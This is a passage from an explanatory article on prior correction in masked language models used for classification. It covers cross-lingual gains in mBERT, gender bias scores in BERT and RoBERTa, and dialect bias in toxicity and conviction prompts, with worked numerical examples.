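| Languages | Number | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of the pre-training text | 12 | 24.2 |
| Absent from it | 12 | 19.9 |
| Absent, in a script the model hadn't seen | 2 | 9.0 |

This pattern makes sense because correcting the bias can only reveal evidence the model has extracted from the text, and mBERT extracts less from languages it wasn't trained on. It probably still gets some from names, loanwords and its training on related languages. Nie and colleagues also note that machine translation often leaves words from another language in the text, so even text in unseen scripts wasn't entirely unfamiliar.

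Uyghur and Odia show two different kinds of failure. The uncorrected model scored about 25% on both, the same as guessing. On Uyghur, no correction got above 29.5%, which suggests that the model could extract almost nothing from the text. On Odia, correcting with the average over unlabelled test text reached only 28.9%, but offsets trained on labelled examples reached 45.2%. The model's outputs for the Odia stories therefore contained some useful information that the unlabelled correction failed to recover.

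Nie and colleagues also conclude that Indo-European and Dravidian languages benefit more than Austronesian and Niger-Congo ones. That conclusion is doubtful because they list Shona, Sesotho and Swahili as Dravidian, when all three are Bantu languages, which belong to Niger-Congo. Once these are reclassified, the mean gain in mBERT's accuracy from the test-text average is 21.2 points for the six Niger-Congo languages and 20.7 for the six Indo-European ones, including English. Odia lowers the Indo-European mean, and that family's median gain is still about four points higher, but a few languages on one task can't establish a difference between families.

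The paper lists only English templates and label words. If the prompts were in English for every language, the model read a Swahili story, for example, and then filled a blank in an English prompt, and this switch may have contributed to the prior. Translating the label words would test this, but it would also change their frequency and tokenization, so each language would need its own measurement of the prior.

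## When the words name groups of people

Some of the words that shift a label's score name groups of people. If the pre-training text often mentions a religion in hostile contexts, the religion's name alone may raise the score of "toxic" at the blank, much as "service" can raise the score of "terrible" in a restaurant review. A dialect can have the same effect even when the text names no group. The intrinsic bias then becomes a social bias, because the classifier makes more mistakes on texts about that group or by its members.

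Suppose a template sorts comments into toxic and harmless, with the same evidence as in the earlier worked example (+1 on average for toxic comments, −1 for harmless ones, standard deviation 1). With no bias, the classifier flags 15.9% of harmless comments as toxic. If a group's name adds 1 to the log-odds of "toxic", it flags 50% of the harmless comments that mention the group. It also misses fewer of the toxic ones, so accuracy on comments that mention the group falls only from 84.1% to 73.9%. If one comment in ten mentions the group, overall accuracy falls by only one point, so the bias is easy to miss when overall accuracy is the only measure.

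### A bias score that subtracts the prior

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, measure such associations in BERT with a short template:

1. Give the model "[MASK] is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" at the blank.
2. Hide the occupation too, as in "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and record the probability of "he" at the first blank. This is the prior.
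3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the one for "he".

The difference is the log probability bias score. It is positive if the occupation raises the log probability of "he" more than that of "she". The 61.5% in the table is a real measurement for BERT, from *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021). The other probabilities are invented.

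| Sentence | "He" | "She" | Log-odds of "he" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[MASK] is a [MASK]." | 40% | 10% | 1.39 | – |
| "[MASK] is a doctor." | 61.5% | 12.3% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| "[MASK] is a teacher." | 30% | 15% | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| "[MASK] is a nurse." | 10% | 60% | −1.79 | −3.18 |

Each score is the sentence's log-odds minus 1.39, the log-odds in the first row. This is contextual calibration with "he" and "she" as the label words, the occupation in place of the text, and a mask as the only null input. The subtraction changes the sign of the log-odds for "teacher", and in classification it can change the predicted label.

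In classification, what remains after subtracting the prior is evidence about the text, whereas Kurita and colleagues call it the bias. Subtracting a fixed offset from "he" or "she" can't change their score, because the offset appears in both sentences and cancels. Delobelle and colleagues point to an earlier study of a Dutch RoBERTa that took the opposite view. It counted the prior towards male pronouns as bias but not the link between pronouns and professions, on the grounds that such a link is expected in a language with grammatical gender.

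Another common score, CrowS-Pairs, compares two nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. The model predicts each shared word while the differing words stay visible, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely. An unbiased model should score 50%. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) explains that predicting the shared words instead of the differing ones controls for unequal word frequencies in the training data. By Bayes' rule, this also leaves out the prior probability of the differing words. However, a model that barely knows the language would also score about 50%, so *AmchiBias* (2026), which tests stereotypes about Goan identity groups in English and Konkani, also checks whether the model can tell meaningful sentences from nonsense.

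### The same question in other words

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, applied Kurita and colleagues' score to RoBERTa-base with lists of positive and negative character traits. They then reworded the template and counted how many traits the model associated more with men:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
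| "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing the tense makes a model that associated most traits with women associate most of them with men. The positive and negative columns move together, which suggests that the wording changes an offset common to all traits and that the doubly masked sentence fails to remove it. Kurita and colleagues also found similar percentages for both kinds of trait in BERT, which associated 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits more with men. This is hard to read as a stereotype about either kind.

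Delobelle and colleagues found a possible reason. They compared the probabilities of gendered words in several templates that are meant to carry no meaning, using "This is the ___" as the reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was at most 0.22 for seven of these templates but 0.83 for "The ___ is a [MASK]", which is higher than the 0.72 for a sentence about "a nurse with superior technical skills". Adding a second mask is apparently a poor way to represent the absence of information, as it was in some of the classification tests.

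Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, answer the objection with statistics. They keep the prior correction but use six templates and fit a regression in which each template and each trait word has its own baseline. Sentences to which the model assigns higher probability get more weight. In a replication of one earlier study, gender explained 50% of the variation in scores for male-dominated professions and 13% for balanced ones. In a second replication, it explained only 6%, so they call that bias small even though it is statistically significant.

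The regression resolves only part of the objection. A baseline for each template accounts for a shift that affects men and women equally, but Seshadri and colleagues' rewordings changed the gap between the two. Capturing that change would require a separate gender effect for each template, and six templates are few for estimating how much those effects vary.

### Do the scores predict unfair results?

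Kurita and colleagues tested their score on a task in which a classifier built on BERT decides which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. The classifier gave "neither" a higher probability for female pronouns (13.9%) than for male ones (11.5%). The probability of "neither" for female pronouns also rose with the male bias score of the text's topics (rank correlation 0.207). This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks, although Kurita and colleagues call the probability and the bias score highly correlated.

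Most later studies compare models to see whether those with worse scores also produce less fair applications. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models, both masked and left-to-right. They fine-tuned each to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how much the false positive rate varied between groups mentioned in the text. The table gives the correlation between this variation and the variation in Kurita and colleagues' score.

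| Application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |

With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlation of 0.73 is significant. The others may be weak partly because the scores and the applications measure different things. When the researchers recomputed another score, based on distances between embeddings, using toxic words instead of pleasant and unpleasant ones, all six of its correlations with the two applications rose, the largest to 0.49.

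Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models to predict people's professions from their biographies. Some bias scores correlated closely with the gap between men and women in these predictions, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated much less. With only five models, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant, so the comparison is inconclusive. Delobelle and colleagues recommend testing the application itself for bias.

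Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, tested 13 masked models without fine-tuning. They compared each model's scores for "he" and "she" across 60 occupations with the gap between genders in how well it predicted the words people chose to fill blanks. They report only the signs of the correlations. The absolute values of their published figures have a correlation of −0.04, but with 13 models the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

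They also explain why the two need not go together. In their example, four groups are named after the points of the compass, and southerners use "northern" as a negative word while northerners never use it. Removing the association between "northern" and negative sentiment does not help the classifier on texts by northerners and makes it worse on texts by southerners. Bias against a group's name matters most for texts that mention the group, whoever writes them, and Cabello and colleagues measured a different kind of unfairness.

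The choice of test data can create or hide a correlation between a bias score and bias in an application. An earlier experiment had found a strong link between the two when both were measured on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reran it with the score measured on another dataset, and the link disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) studied older models that give each word one fixed vector, and matched the words in the scores to those in the applications. The scores then predicted bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but not in detecting hate speech.

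Newer studies still disagree. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that bias carries over from pre-trained models when people prompt them, and attributes earlier null results partly to mismatched metrics. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Neither bears directly on masked models that classify through label words. A closer link between bias scores and classification is plausible there, because both come from the model's prediction at a blank, with no fine-tuning in between.

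### A correction that left the gap

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers gave language models, including RoBERTa, tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, and no prompt mentioned race. One template for RoBERTa was "He is accused of committing a crime. He says: '...' He should be [MASK]", with "acquitted" and "convicted" as the label words. The researchers divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without the tweet. This is an output correction with an empty null input.

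After the correction, RoBERTa still chose "convicted" for 72.7% of the tweets in African American English and 60.9% of those in Standardized American English. When the prompt described a murderer and the options were "life" and "death", it chose "death" for 33.4% of the African American English tweets and 30.0% of the Standardized American English ones. The tweets contained no evidence about any crime, so these differences show unequal treatment, not unequal error rates.

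No single offset would close the gap. If the log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread in both dialects, the two conviction rates correspond to means a third of a standard deviation apart. If the threshold were moved so that RoBERTa convicted half of the speakers of Standardized American English, it would still convict about 63% of speakers of the other dialect.

### What an even label prior changes

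In the toxic comment example, we now assume that the model favours "toxic" by 2 on every text and by a further 1 on texts that mention the group. We also assume that one comment in ten mentions the group, and that half of the comments are toxic, both among those that mention the group and among the rest. The table gives the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags.

| Correction | No mention of the group | Mention of the group |
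|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| A perfect null input (subtract 2) | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| The average over the test texts (subtract 2.1) | 13.6% | 46.0% |
| A separate offset for each kind of text (subtract 2 or 3) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Evening out the prior helps everyone here, including people who write about the group. But the gap grows from 14 points to 34, because the uncorrected model flagged nearly everything and so could hardly flag text about the group more often. A team that tracks only the gap could conclude that the correction introduced a bias.

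The result is different if the model understands one group's texts less well. RoBERTa-large's pseudo-perplexity was 44.8 on Hofmann and colleagues' African American English tweets and 12.3 on the others, so its evidence may well be weaker on the former. Suppose the evidence averages ±1.5 for one dialect and ±0.5 for the other, and both share an offset of 1 towards "toxic". The classifier then flags 31% of harmless texts in the first dialect and 69% in the second. Removing the offset lowers these rates to 7% and 31% and narrows the gap from 38 points to 24. The same prior adds more false flags where the evidence is weaker, and an output correction can remove that part of the gap.

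Using separate offsets requires knowing which texts each one applies to. As with the aspect words in product reviews, null inputs can estimate the offset for a name that has its own slot in the template, but not for a name in the body of a comment. A dialect has no single word to isolate. Null inputs like "An empty sentence." contain neither names nor dialect, so there is no direct reason to expect He and colleagues' update to reduce the shifts they cause. The update could still change such shifts incidentally, but He and colleagues did not test that.

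Real differences between groups also complicate the target. *Hurtful Words* (2020) applied Kurita and colleagues' score to a BERT model for clinical notes and compared the results with how common each disease is among men and women, because a significant score may reflect a true difference. In moderation, following the true frequencies can lead to unequal false positive rates. If three quarters of the comments that mention a group are toxic, the most accurate threshold for those comments flags 33% of the harmless ones, twice the rate for other comments. Choosing between accuracy and equal false positive rates is a policy decision that estimating the prior cannot settle.

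### Few tests on template-based classifiers

Recent hate-speech systems use blanks and label words, but tests that break down their errors by group are hard to find. Zubair (2025), in *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu*, tuned prompts for multilingual BERT to sort comments into toxic and non-toxic. The thesis evaluates them with overall accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and lists as a limitation that it does not separate religious, gender-based and racial hate. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, use a masked model to sort comments by the kind of information needed to judge them, then classify the simplest ones as hateful or not. The sorting step averages the raw probabilities of each category's label words without dividing by a prior. Training on labelled comments may reduce bias between the categories without necessarily reducing bias between the groups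 that the comments mention.

A test on existing models would need little new data. Researchers would take harmless and toxic comments that name a group, swap in the names of other groups, and run RoBERTa on every version with the same template and label words. Reporting the false positive rate for each name before and after an output correction, and before and after a null-input update, would show how much of the difference between groups each method removes.
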